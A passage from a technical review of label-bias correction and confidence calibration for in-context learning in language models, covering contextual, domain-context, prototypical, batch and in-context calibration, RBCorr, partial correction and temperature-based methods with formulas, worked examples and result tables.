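A few wrong examples among many right ones do less damage. *MIR-Bench* (2025) gave 15 models between 64 and 1,024 examples of a pattern, with up to three quarters of the answers wrong, and describes their accuracy as quite robust. But the examples in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025) contained written reasoning, and there wrong examples made little difference when the prompt had four or five but cut accuracy by nearly half when it had 40. The probabilities of generated tokens stayed high and stable after correct reasoning but fluctuated after incorrect reasoning.

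Misleading text can also raise confidence. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) gave models false passages instead of labeled examples, and the models became more certain of their wrong answers than they had been of their right answers without the passages. False passages may raise confidence where flipped labels lower it because a passage can state the false answer outright, while a flipped label only contradicts the answer the model would have given for a different input.

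## Contextual calibration and other ways to divide out the label prior

Label words, option letters and demonstrations can all shift a model's label prior. Dividing each prediction by an estimate of that prior should undo the shift. Contextual calibration estimates the prior with one extra run of the model. Most later methods also divide by the prior but estimate it differently.

### How contextual calibration works

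The method has four steps:

1. Keep the template and demonstrations, and put a content-free input such as "N/A" where the test input would go.
2. Record the probability of each label, renormalized over the labels.
3. For each test input, divide each label's probability by the one recorded in step 2.
4. Divide the results by their total, so that they add up to one.

With $C$ for the template and demonstrations and $x_{\text{cf}}$ for the content-free input, the corrected probability is

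$$P_{\text{CC}}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x, C) \,/\, P(y \mid x_{\text{cf}}, C)}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x, C) \,/\, P(y' \mid x_{\text{cf}}, C)}$$

In Zhao and colleagues' sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8% for "N/A". Suppose it gives "Positive" 0.60 for a real review:

| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Review | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Ratio | 0.971 | 1.047 |
| Corrected probability | 0.48 | 0.52 |

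The prediction changes to "Negative". With two labels, the method just moves the cut-off for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%, because "Positive" has the higher ratio only above that probability.

Zhao and colleagues' formula applies the softmax function to the ratios instead of step 4. This doesn't change which label wins, which was all they needed, but it does change the confidence. A review that starts at 0.99 for "Positive" ends up at 0.98 after step 4 and at 0.83 after softmax. Later work, such as *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026), renormalizes instead.

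Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a marker that some models use for a blank. For questions about facts, they replaced only the subject, as in "N/A was born in".

For free-text answers, they corrected the first token's probabilities over the whole vocabulary, and subtracting the content-free probabilities worked better than dividing by them. Dividing by a content-free probability close to zero can make the ratio extremely large, so Wang and colleagues never divide by less than $10^{-10}$. Most of these methods still can't handle open-ended answers because, as *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026) points out, they need a finite set of labels.

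### Results on GPT-3 in 2021

Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-3 models without instruction tuning. These are the percentage accuracies for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters. TREC has six types of question, and LAMA tests factual recall.

| Test | No examples | No examples, corrected | Four examples | Four examples, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43.9 | 73.9 | 61.0 | 85.9 |
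| TREC | 47.4 | 57.4 | 60.2 | 69.7 |
| DBpedia | 22.0 | 59.7 | 84.6 | 86.9 |
| SST-2 | 71.6 | 75.8 | 93.6 | 94.3 |
| RTE | 57.8 | 57.8 | 58.7 | 60.4 |
| LAMA | 23.5 | 30.1 | 62.0 | 61.8 |

Zhao and colleagues put the largest gain at 30.0 points, although the gain on DBpedia without examples was 37.7. Little changed where the model already did well, but the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3's accuracy on SST-2 with eight examples rose from 54.0% to 82.0%. Across 15 templates for SST-2, the correction also raised average accuracy and reduced the spread between templates.

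"Calibrate Before Use" tested contextual calibration's estimate of the label prior by using the true labels of AG News to search for the best divisor for each label. Contextual calibration, which uses no labels, came close to this oracle, so a better fixed divisor could have helped little on that test. The test doesn't show whether a divisor that varies with the input would do better.

The choice of content-free input mattered. These are accuracies in percent for SST-2 with one example and AG News with none:

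| Content-free input | SST-2 | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| Empty string | 72.9 | 64.7 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| Average of three inputs | 79.0 | 66.5 |
| Random keystrokes | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |

Correcting with any of the inputs beat no correction, but the best and worst inputs were 9 to 10 points apart on each test. "abc" was among the better choices for SST-2 and the worst for AG News, so a researcher without labeled data can't know in advance which input to use.

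### The correction as Bayes' rule

The division follows from Bayes' rule under certain assumptions. Let $P$ be the model's distribution for a given prompt and $Q$ the true distribution in the task:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}, \qquad Q(y \mid x) = \frac{Q(x \mid y)\,Q(y)}{Q(x)}$$

Suppose the model is right about what the texts of each class look like, so that $P(x \mid y) = Q(x \mid y)$, and wrong only about how common the classes are. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

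$$Q(y \mid x) \propto P(y \mid x)\,\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}$$

So the right correction divides by the model's label prior $P(y)$ and multiplies by the true class frequencies $Q(y)$. Contextual calibration replaces $P(y)$ with the label probabilities the model gives when the input is "N/A". It also leaves out $Q(y)$, which is correct only if all classes are equally common. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023) gives this derivation and also leaves out $Q(y)$, because a few demonstrations are not enough to estimate it.

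The remaining ratio, $P(y \mid x)/P(y)$, has the same form as domain PMI, Holtzman and colleagues' score for competing wordings based on pointwise mutual information. The methods differ only in the denominator, where domain PMI replaces the whole prompt with a short neutral phrase, while contextual calibration keeps the demonstrations and so also removes the bias they cause.

### Is the bias the same for every input?

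The main evidence that label bias can leave a model's ranking intact comes from a sentiment prompt on which GPT-3 overused "Positive". A cut-off of 68% on the probability of "Positive" classified 94% of reviews correctly, which a single cut-off could do only because the model ranked the reviews properly.

But distortions other than a constant shift would also pass this test. If the model also doubled the log-odds of every review, the reviews would stay in the same order and some single cut-off would work equally well. The result therefore supports a fixed correction only for choosing labels.

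Other results suggest that the bias does vary. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that the prior changes from one query to the next, so a single estimate loses accuracy, but estimating it separately for every query takes too much computation. As a compromise, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* estimates one prior for each value of a feature that might mislead the model, such as the gender of the person in a biography. In the multiple-choice tests described earlier, PriDe's single prior for each letter left most order-dependent answers unstable.

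### Does a meaningless input reveal the bias?

A model may have good reason to prefer one label for "N/A". Take the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, with the labels "entailment", "neutral" and "contradiction". If both texts are "N/A", a careful reader might answer "neutral", because a text without content supports no conclusion. An unbiased model could therefore give these probabilities:

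| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Real pair of sentences | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Corrected probability | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

Contextual calibration treats the sensible answer to "N/A" as bias and turns a correct "neutral" into "entailment".

A reader might also answer "entailment", since any sentence follows from itself. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) found that Google's PaLM 2 leaned toward "entailment" when both parts of a question-and-answer pair were "N/A". On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, contextual calibration lowered the small PaLM 2's accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9% but raised the large PaLM 2's from 64.7% to 69.7%.

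"N/A" is not neutral in sentiment tasks either. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) applied the correction to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on three sets of reviews. The corrected predictions leaned slightly more toward the positive class than before, and a longer string of "N/A"s increased this lean. Strings of random English words of the same length did not have this effect.

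*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* objects that nobody has verified that such strings are content-free for a language model. It instead has the model generate texts and estimates $P(y)$ from them, which is closer to what Bayes' rule requires but takes many more runs.

### Should the corrected prior be uniform?

Suppose a hospital sorts patients' messages into "routine" and "urgent", and 80% of them are routine. The model assigns "routine" a probability of 0.60 when the input is "N/A" and 0.50 when the input is one particular message.

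| Calculation | Odds, routine to urgent | Probability of "routine" |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| Divided by the label prior | 1 to 1.5 | 0.40 |
| Also multiplied by the true frequencies (0.80 and 0.20) | 2.67 to 1 | 0.73 |

The model's bias toward "routine" is weaker than the facts justify, so removing it with contextual calibration moves the probability in the wrong direction.

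Dividing out the label prior can lower accuracy. Suppose 20% of messages are urgent and the rest are routine, and the evidence in each message points to the right class 75% of the time, always with odds of 3 to 1. With a uniform prior, the system follows the evidence and is right 75% of the time. With the true frequencies as the prior, a message that looks urgent has odds of 3 × 1/4, or 0.75 to 1, of being urgent, so the system always answers "routine" and is right 80% of the time.

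A hospital might still want the uniform prior, because the system that uses the true prior, though more accurate overall, never finds an urgent message. If missing an urgent message is four times as bad as a false alarm, the uniform prior gives the best decisions. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* notes the connection to cost-sensitive learning, where rare classes get extra weight. The uniform prior also gives higher accuracy averaged over the classes (75% against 50%). Even so, 0.40 is not the probability that the message is routine.

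Bias toward a label name is hard to distinguish from a real difference in class size. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) describes this problem for CLIP, a model that matches images to class names. CLIP gives too little probability to certain names, such as an aircraft model without its manufacturer, and some classes in the data really are small. Both effects change the logits by one constant per class, so a researcher can't tell from the class names alone which cause is at work. The paper's method builds one candidate prior for each cause and uses the images to choose between them.

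### Random words from the task

Fei and colleagues' domain-context calibration addresses a bias that "N/A" can't show, which comes from the subject matter of the task. In a test where a model labels tweets as "hate" or "neutral", GPT-J showed no preference when the input was random English words. When the input was random words from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" 0.95. The method therefore draws words at random from the unlabeled test texts, strings together as many as an average text contains, and averages the resulting probabilities over $M = 20$ such strings:

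$$\bar{P}(y \mid C) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y \mid \text{random text}_j, C)$$

The prediction is then the label with the highest $P(y \mid x, C)/\bar{P}(y \mid C)$. If the model gives "hate" a probability of 0.90 for a tweet, the odds are 9 to 1. The prior odds are 19 to 1, so the corrected odds are 9 to 19, which is a probability of 0.32.

With no demonstrations, GPT-J's average macro-F1 on three tweet tests was 56.0. Contextual calibration lowered it to 30.9, and domain-context calibration raised it to 65.9. With eight demonstrations, text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model, scored 58.5 without calibration, 57.3 with contextual calibration and 71.9 with domain-context calibration.

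Meaningless label names such as "X" and "Y" also avoid the bias, but GPT-J did best with the informative names "hate" and "neutral" after the correction.

Whether the preference for "hate" is an error depends on the class frequencies. Fei and colleagues give the example of a model labeling patients "sick" or "healthy" from medical descriptions. Such descriptions usually concern sick people, so a preference for "sick" would be reasonable in a hospital, though not on a test with equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. They also suggest that test designers may create the preference for "hate" by choosing harmless tweets that look hateful.

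### Clusters of predictions instead of a prior

Han, Hao and colleagues (2022), in *Prototypical Calibration for Few-shot Learning of Language Models*, do not divide by a prior at all. They run the model on unlabeled texts from the task and represent each text by the log-probabilities of its labels. Then they fit a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters to these points, one cluster per class:

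$$P(\mathbf{z}) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \alpha_n\, \mathcal{N}(\mathbf{z};\, \mu_n, \Sigma_n)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the list of log-probabilities for a text, $\mu_n$ and $\Sigma_n$ are the centre and shape of cluster $n$, and $\alpha_n$ is its share of the texts. They match clusters to labels by how probable each label is at a cluster's centre. The fit depends on its random starting point, so they repeat it 100 times and keep the fit whose clusters match the labels most clearly. A new text gets the label of the cluster that fits it best.

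Suppose there are two labels, and the log-odds of "Positive" cluster around 2.0 for favourable reviews and 0.6 for unfavourable ones, with equal spread. The boundary is then halfway, at 1.3. A review with a raw probability of 0.75 for "Positive" has log-odds of 1.1, so the method calls it negative. Clusters of different shapes give a curved boundary, which correcting for the label prior cannot produce.

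Across nine tests and five models, the method was on average 13 points more accurate than the uncorrected predictions and 6 points more accurate than contextual calibration. Its accuracy also varied less between prompts. With eight demonstrations on SST-2, GPT-2-XL had an average accuracy of 57.0% uncorrected, 73.9% with contextual calibration and 88.0% with clustering. The standard deviation over five prompts was 9.0 points uncorrected, 11.6 with contextual calibration and 1.3 with clustering. The method did not help GPT-2-XL on RTE, where the model's predictions contained too little information to form separate clusters.

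The shares $\alpha_n$ estimate how common each class is, which is the $Q(y)$ missing from the other methods. Han and colleagues don't use the shares to classify, because the unlabeled texts may have a different mix of classes from the test set. This protects against an unrepresentative sample, but it loses information about the true class frequencies when the sample is representative.

### The average over real inputs

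Batch calibration, from Zhou and colleagues, replaces the content-free input with the test inputs themselves. It averages the log-probability of each label over $M$ unlabeled inputs and subtracts the average from each prediction:

$$s(y \mid x) = \log P(y \mid x, C) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log P(y \mid x_i, C)$$

Applying softmax to $s$ gives probabilities. If inputs arrive in batches, a running average can replace the average over all inputs. *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (2023) also reweights classes using unlabeled inputs, and treats the content-free input as an approximation for when no unlabeled inputs are available.

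These are accuracies in percent for PaLM 2 with one demonstration per class. In WiC, the model judges whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

| Test | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context | Prototypical | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, small model | 93.6 | 95.5 | 94.3 | 95.7 | 95.4 |
| QNLI, small model | 81.2 | 56.9 | 65.6 | 69.8 | 82.5 |
| CB, small model | 45.7 | 29.6 | 65.7 | 81.1 | 78.2 |
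| WiC, small model | 50.7 | 50.6 | 50.0 | 51.4 | 61.1 |
| Average of 13 tests, small model | 66.2 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 67.7 | 74.4 |
| Average of 13 tests, large model | 75.2 | 77.8 | 76.9 | 76.1 | 81.1 |

All the methods worked on film reviews. On tasks that compare two texts, content-free inputs often gave misleading estimates of the label prior, and prototypical calibration's clusters were unstable. Its score on QNLI had a standard deviation of 17.7 points over five sets of demonstrations. Batch calibration was the most reliable, although it lowered the large model's score by about three points on each of two paraphrase tests.

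Batch calibration can introduce errors because an average over real inputs reflects the true mix of classes as well as the model's bias. Suppose an unbiased model gives favourable reviews log-odds of +2 for "Positive" and unfavourable ones −2, and 80% of the reviews are favourable. The average is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. Subtracting it moves a mildly favourable review from log-odds of 1 (probability 0.73) to −0.2 (probability 0.45), which flips the prediction although the model had no bias to correct.

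### A prior from the demonstrations

Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, designed in-context calibration to correct a bias that comes from the topics of the demonstrations. They gave GPT-J several sets of news stories with the same labels in the same order. The model's average probability for "business" on new stories was 0.34 when the demonstrations all had something to do with business, and 0.25 when the demonstrations leaned toward world news. Contextual calibration can miss this bias because "N/A" has no topic. In-context calibration uses neither a content-free string nor test inputs.

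Their method treats each of the $K$ demonstrations in turn as a test input, with the other demonstrations as the prompt. It does this once with the original text $x_i$ and once with its words shuffled, $R(x_i)$:

$$\hat{P}(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Big[\lambda\, P(y \mid x_i, C_{-i}) + (1-\lambda)\, P(y \mid R(x_i), C_{-i})\Big]$$

$C_{-i}$ is the prompt without demonstration $i$, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Shuffling removes the sentence's meaning and leaves the associations of its words.

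Calibrating with the shuffled texts raised GPT-J's average macro-F1 from 0.48 to 0.60 over 27 tests with eight demonstrations. Replacing the shuffled texts with "N/A" gave 0.49, and replacing them with random words from the test set gave 0.57. Jang and colleagues also replaced the labels with meaningless strings of digits, so that the model had to learn the task from the demonstrations, and calibration then raised the score from 0.40 to 0.49. But a prior estimated from eight texts is rough, and if six of them are favourable reviews, it will again mix the model's bias with the content of the texts.

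### RBCorr and a direct comparison

*RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) subtracts average log-probabilities, as batch calibration does, but averages over a set of about 100 questions in which each answer is correct equally often. In the example with 80% favourable reviews, a balanced set gives an average of (2 − 2)/2 = 0, so the correction leaves the unbiased model unchanged. Picking a balanced set requires knowing the answers. The corrected prior is still uniform, so RBCorr would also remove a justified preference for a common class.

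The methods differ in what they need for each new prompt:

| Method | Runs of the model to estimate the prior | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 1 to 3 | None |
| Domain-context | 20 | About 50 unlabeled texts |
| Prototypical | One per unlabeled text | Over 500 texts for PaLM 2 to give stable results |
| Batch | None beyond the test inputs | About 10 unlabeled inputs |
| In-context, eight demonstrations | 16 | The demonstrations |
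| RBCorr | One per calibration question | About 100 questions with known answers |

Bhatt and Ivanova compared three of them on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with two demonstrations. The first column of figures gives the pretrained model's accuracy in percent, and the others give the change in percentage points:

| Test | Uncorrected | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, yes/no | 74.2 | +11.8 | +12.1 | +12.4 |
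| Reading comprehension, yes/no | 59.0 | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| SNLI (entailment) | 49.0 | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| MNLI (entailment) | 49.2 | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 |
| MMLU, social science | 69.7 | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 52.1 | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

Contextual calibration had the best result on SNLI, an entailment test, so "N/A" can be a useful input even for entailment. On MMLU, however, it made label bias much worse. Bhatt and Ivanova measure this bias as the share of answers that would have to change to match the true mix of letters. On the social science questions, contextual calibration raised this share from 3.8% to 38.6%. The model must have strongly preferred some letters when given "N/A" but hardly preferred any on real questions, so dividing by its "N/A" probabilities introduced a bias.

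RBCorr's small advantage over batch calibration is weak evidence of how the two would compare in practice. All the study's tests used equally common classes, in which case both methods estimate nearly the same averages. RBCorr also used known answers, which the other two methods did not.

All three methods helped the instruction-tuned version of the model less. Over ten tests, the average gains were 0.9 points for contextual calibration, 1.3 for batch calibration and 1.7 for RBCorr, compared with 1.4, 6.5 and 7.0 for the pretrained version.

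Bhatt and Ivanova also tested whether a researcher can reuse an estimated prior. They counted reuse as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in bias. Reusing an estimate from another dataset succeeded in 21.9% of cases, and reusing one from another model or another style of prompt succeeded in 10.4%. Anyone who edits a prompt therefore usually has to estimate its prior again.

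### Partial correction

A researcher who doubts that the classes are equally common can remove only part of the prior by raising it to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$P_{\alpha}(y \mid x) \propto \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\hat{P}(y)^{\alpha}}$$

Under Bayes' rule, this assumes the true class frequencies are proportional to $\hat{P}(y)^{1-\alpha}$. If the model's prior is 80% to 20% and $\alpha$ is 0.75, the assumed frequencies are about 59% to 41%. The method does not base this assumption on the data, so $\alpha$ has to be chosen using labeled examples.

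Zhou and colleagues used labeled examples to choose the strength of batch calibration for each test. The small PaLM 2 model's average accuracy rose from 74.3% to 75.3%, with gains on six tests and losses on five.

A larger and less favourable test comes from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AnyJev Technical Report*, an early report from Nokia on software that turns a language model's option probabilities into decisions. They set $\alpha$ to 0.75 after tests on 230 combinations of model and question with known answers. On three smaller tests, the batch prior then raised average accuracy by 0.7 to 2.9 points. Afterwards they ran two Qwen models on 46,320 decisions. These are accuracies in percent, with option orders averaged in every row:

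| Correction | Yes/no, Qwen3.5-9B | Yes/no, Qwen3-32B | Two to ten options, Qwen3.5-9B | Two to ten options, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 76.0 | 67.7 | 70.4 |
| Batch prior, $\alpha$ = 0.75 | 74.6 | 73.0 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| Batch prior, $\alpha$ = 1 | 70.7 | 70.1 | 63.7 | 65.0 |
| Content-free prior, $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 71.9 | 66.6 | 69.4 | 70.4 |
| Content-free prior, $\alpha$ = 0.75 | 66.4 | 62.4 | 69.5 | 70.1 |
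| Content-free prior, $\alpha$ = 1 | 60.7 | 58.2 | 68.6 | 68.9 |

For many of the yes/no questions, one answer was much more common than the other. Always giving the more common answer to each question would have been right 73.6% of the time. Accuracy fell as the correction removed more of the prior, and at full strength both kinds of correction did worse than this baseline. A smaller $\alpha$ reduced the loss but never raised accuracy above the uncorrected level.

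Correcting with the content-free prior raised the smaller model's accuracy by up to 1.8 points on questions with two to ten options. But across all decisions combined, every correction lowered the accuracy of both models.

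## Whether removing label bias makes confidence match accuracy

Most tests of prior correction measure accuracy or F1. Zhou and colleagues, for instance, report only accuracy for batch calibration. But a correction can raise accuracy and still leave a model 95% confident in answers that are right 80% of the time. Few studies have measured calibration itself, and their results conflict.

### Why it should help, and why it may not

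If a model correctly estimates how likely the input is under each label, replacing a wrong label prior with the true class frequencies gives the true probabilities by Bayes' rule, and these are calibrated. *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* argues that models usually meet this condition. In tests of 12 models on 12 tasks, it finds that they represent the texts of each class well, and it attributes their errors mainly to wrong label priors.

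The case against starts from a formula in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*. With $P$ for the model's distribution, $Q$ for the true one and label 0 as a reference, it splits the error in the log-odds of label $c$ into two terms:

$$\log\frac{Q(c \mid x)}{Q(0 \mid x)} = \log\frac{P(c \mid x)}{P(0 \mid x)} + \underbrace{\log\frac{Q(c)\,P(0)}{Q(0)\,P(c)}}_{\text{wrong prior}} + \underbrace{\log\frac{Q(x \mid c)\,P(x \mid 0)}{Q(x \mid 0)\,P(x \mid c)}}_{\text{misread evidence}}$$

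A constant can remove the wrong-prior term because that term is the same for every input. The misread-evidence term changes with the input, so no constant will correct a model that treats weak evidence as strong.

Estienne, Ferrer and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Calibration through Prior Adaptation for Text Classification using Large Language Models*, put the available corrections into one formula:

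$$\log \tilde{P}(y \mid x) = \alpha \log P(y \mid x) + \beta_y + \gamma$$

Here $\gamma$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Prior correction sets $\alpha = 1$ and chooses a constant $\beta_y$ for each label. Temperature scaling sets every $\beta_y$ to 0 and chooses $\alpha$.

Suppose half of a set of film reviews are favourable. Half of all the reviews sound favourable and half sound unfavourable, and this impression is right 80% of the time either way, so the correct odds are always 4 to 1 that the impression is right. A biased model starts from these correct odds but multiplies the odds of "Positive" by 6. It gives "Positive" 0.96 for reviews that sound favourable and 0.60 for the others. A biased and overconfident model first cubes the correct odds, to 64 to 1, and then multiplies the odds of "Positive" by 6. It gives "Positive" 0.997 for reviews that sound favourable and "Negative"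 0.914 for the others.

The table assumes a perfect estimate of the bias and a temperature that minimizes log loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the right label.

| Correction | Biased: accuracy | Biased: ECE | Biased and overconfident: accuracy | Biased and overconfident: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.280 | 80% | 0.156 |
| Prior correction | 80% | 0 | 80% | 0.185 |
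| Temperature scaling | 50% | 0.190 | 80% | 0.092 |
| Both | 80% | 0 | 80% | 0 |

Prior correction completely fixes the biased model. It raises the ECE of the overconfident model, because the bias had been lowering that model's confidence in its "Negative" answers. Without the bias, the model is 98.5% confident in every answer.

Whether prior correction helps also depends on the measure. For the overconfident model, it raises the ECE but lowers the log loss from 0.878 to 0.847. Both log losses are worse than the 0.693 that a model would get by always answering 50%.

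### A test on recent models

Dhar and colleagues make the most direct comparison. Their eight tests cover whether an assistant should call a tool, which of 47 tools it should call, toxic comments, harmful prompts, 60 kinds of user request, medical exam questions, everyday knowledge, and product reviews that describe events that didn't happen. They usually ran each open model on ten samples of 300 inputs per test. They chose the demonstrations at random or by similarity to the test input.

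They measured smoothed ECE, which compares confidence with accuracy using a weighted average of nearby predictions instead of bins, so the result doesn't depend on where a bin ends. These are the averages over the eight tests, or over four for Gemini:

| Correction | Phi-4-mini, random | Phi-4-mini, similar | Gemma-4-E4B, random | Qwen3.5-9B, random | Gemini 2.5 Flash, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
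| None | 0.257 | 0.183 | 0.209 | 0.102 | 0.122 |
| In-context calibration | 0.278 | | | | |
| Average over five demonstration orders | 0.214 | 0.141 | | | |
| Temperature, demonstrations in prompt order | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.076 | 0.073 | 0.082 |
| Temperature, demonstrations held out | 0.091 | 0.086 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.067 |
| CalibFormer | 0.072 | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 0.045 |

In-context calibration, the only prior correction in the table, increased calibration error and lowered Phi-4-mini's average accuracy from 59.0% to 56.2%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence is roughly its accuracy plus its ECE, or 0.847 before the correction and 0.840 after it. The correction would then have barely changed confidence while making more answers wrong.

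On the 60-class test, in-context calibration lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 51.1% and raised the ECE from 0.212 to 0.289. The way it estimates its prior may explain the lost accuracy. It averages the model's predictions on the demonstrations, which is risky when there are many classes. Suppose a prompt has eight demonstrations, each of a different request out of 60, and an unbiased model gives the right request a probability of 0.9 each time and spreads the rest evenly. The average is then about 0.114 for each of the eight requests in the prompt and 0.0017 for each of the others. Dividing by these averages raises the probability of a request missing from the prompt 67-fold relative to one that is present.

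The problem should be worse when demonstrations are chosen for their similarity to the test input, since many of them share its label and the correction would penalize that label. Dhar and colleagues warn of this but give no results for in-context calibration in that setting.

This evidence covers only one method on one model. Jang and colleagues' version of the method also uses shuffled copies of the demonstrations, which the 2026 comparison leaves out. This probably matters little, because leaving them out lowered GPT-J's average macro-F1 only from 0.60 to 0.58 in Jang and colleagues' tests. The comparison also omits contextual and batch calibration. In-context calibration did reduce the ECE on the two tests where Phi-4-mini began with the largest errors, from 0.465 to 0.430 on harmful prompts and from 0.364 to 0.348 on whether to call a tool.

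Temperature scaling removed about two thirds of Phi-4-mini's calibration error without changing any of its answers, so most of that error came from confidence that was too high for the model's accuracy. This doesn't rule out label bias as a cause, because in the worked example temperature scaling also lowered the ECE of the model whose only problem was label bias, while its accuracy stayed at 50%.

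Similar demonstrations lowered the uncorrected ECE without lowering the model's confidence. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 69.8%, and the same rough calculation puts average confidence at 0.881, slightly higher than with random demonstrations.

### Using the demonstrations as a validation set

Temperature scaling normally needs a separate set of labeled examples. Dhar and colleagues use the demonstrations in the prompt instead. A language model reads the prompt from left to right, so its prediction for the fifth demonstration depends only on the first four and the fifth input. A prompt with ten demonstrations therefore contains ten questions with known answers. One version of the method fits a temperature to these predictions. The other fits it to predictions for each demonstration based on a random selection of about half of the remaining ones.

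Both versions fit a new temperature for every test input from a handful of examples, so the temperature is noisy. With random demonstrations, the prompt-order version lowered Gemini's ECE from 0.122 to 0.082 but raised its Brier score, which sums the squared errors over all classes, from 0.246 to 0.261. Gemini's confidence matched its accuracy better on average, but its probabilities were worse overall.

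CalibFormer replaces the fitted temperature with a small neural network of 0.61 million parameters. At each position in the prompt, the network receives five numbers:

1. the probability of the model's top label
2. the probability of its second label
3. whether its previous answer was right
4. the probability it gave to the previous right label
5. the squared error of that probability

The network uses this record to estimate the chance that the model's answer to the test input is right. For example, if the model has been about 95% confident on ten demonstrations but got only six right, the network should give a much lower estimate for a new answer that the model is 95% confident in. The program then finds the temperature that makes the top label's probability equal this estimate. That temperature also sets the probabilities of the other labels, but it doesn't change the model's answer.

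The researchers trained the network once, on three language models and ten datasets that don't appear in the tests. They ignored its errors on the first five positions so that it had to rely on the record in the prompt rather than a general guess about how often models are right. They also rescaled some predictions and replaced some labels so that the training data covered other degrees of overconfidence.

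CalibFormer had the lowest average error for every model and both ways of choosing demonstrations. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it lowered the Brier score and cut the ECE from 0.122 to 0.045 with random demonstrations and from 0.102 to 0.040 with similar ones. Much of the advantage comes from the record of the model's confidence and correctness, and little from the network's design. With only that record as input, the average ECE over three open models was 0.0547, compared with 0.0541 for the full version and 0.181 with no correction. Logistic regression on averages of the same features reached 0.0574.

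The method has limits:

- It works only for classification, where each demonstration has a right answer to check.
- Gemini is the only closed model in the tests. A service that doesn't return probabilities for the prompt needs an extra request for each demonstration.
- It can harm a model that is already well calibrated. Qwen3.5-9B's ECE on the product reviews rose from 0.043 to 0.063 with similar demonstrations.
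- It can't repair wrong answers. Phi-4-mini was right on only 26.4% of the harmful-prompt test, before and after.

A model can also have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrate to Discriminate*, found that models with demonstrations in the prompt gave right and wrong answers the same level of confidence, a problem that ECE does not capture well. Applying a single temperature to every input would not fix this.

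### Studies in which prior correction lowered the error

Abbas, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured ECE for contextual calibration on GPT-J in *Enhancing In-context Learning via Linear Probe Calibration*. They compared it with their own method, which uses labeled examples to fit a matrix and a constant for each label.

| Test | Classes | Uncorrected | Contextual calibration | Fitted with labels |
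|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 0.059 | 0.197 | 0.046 |
| RTE | 2 | 0.047 | 0.083 | 0.042 |
| AG News | 4 | 0.286 | 0.069 | 0.058 |
| SST-5 (sentiment) | 5 | 0.225 | 0.093 | 0.097 |
| TREC | 6 | 0.293 | 0.111 | 0.161 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 0.271 | 0.228 | 0.050 |

Contextual calibration helped on every test with a large initial error and hurt on the two where GPT-J was already well calibrated, which are also the only tests with two classes. The original formula for contextual calibration, which applies softmax to the ratios, could produce this pattern without removing any bias. With two labels and an even prior, the most extreme ratios are 2 and 0, so the confidence can't exceed 0.88. With 14 labels and an even prior, a top label with a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.92 if the other labels share the rest equally. If Abbas and colleagues used this formula, some of the changes in their table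 come from the softmax, which raises confidence when there are many labels and lowers it when there are two.

Estienne and colleagues measured the log loss of GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on SST-2, AG News, TREC and DBpedia. They divided it by the log loss of a system that ignores the text and predicts the class frequencies, so a value above 1 means the model's probabilities are worse than the class frequencies alone. Without correction, the ratio was usually close to 1 or above it, whether the prompt had zero demonstrations or as many as eight. Dividing out a prior estimated from 600 unlabeled texts gave a lower log loss than both the raw probabilities and contextual calibration.

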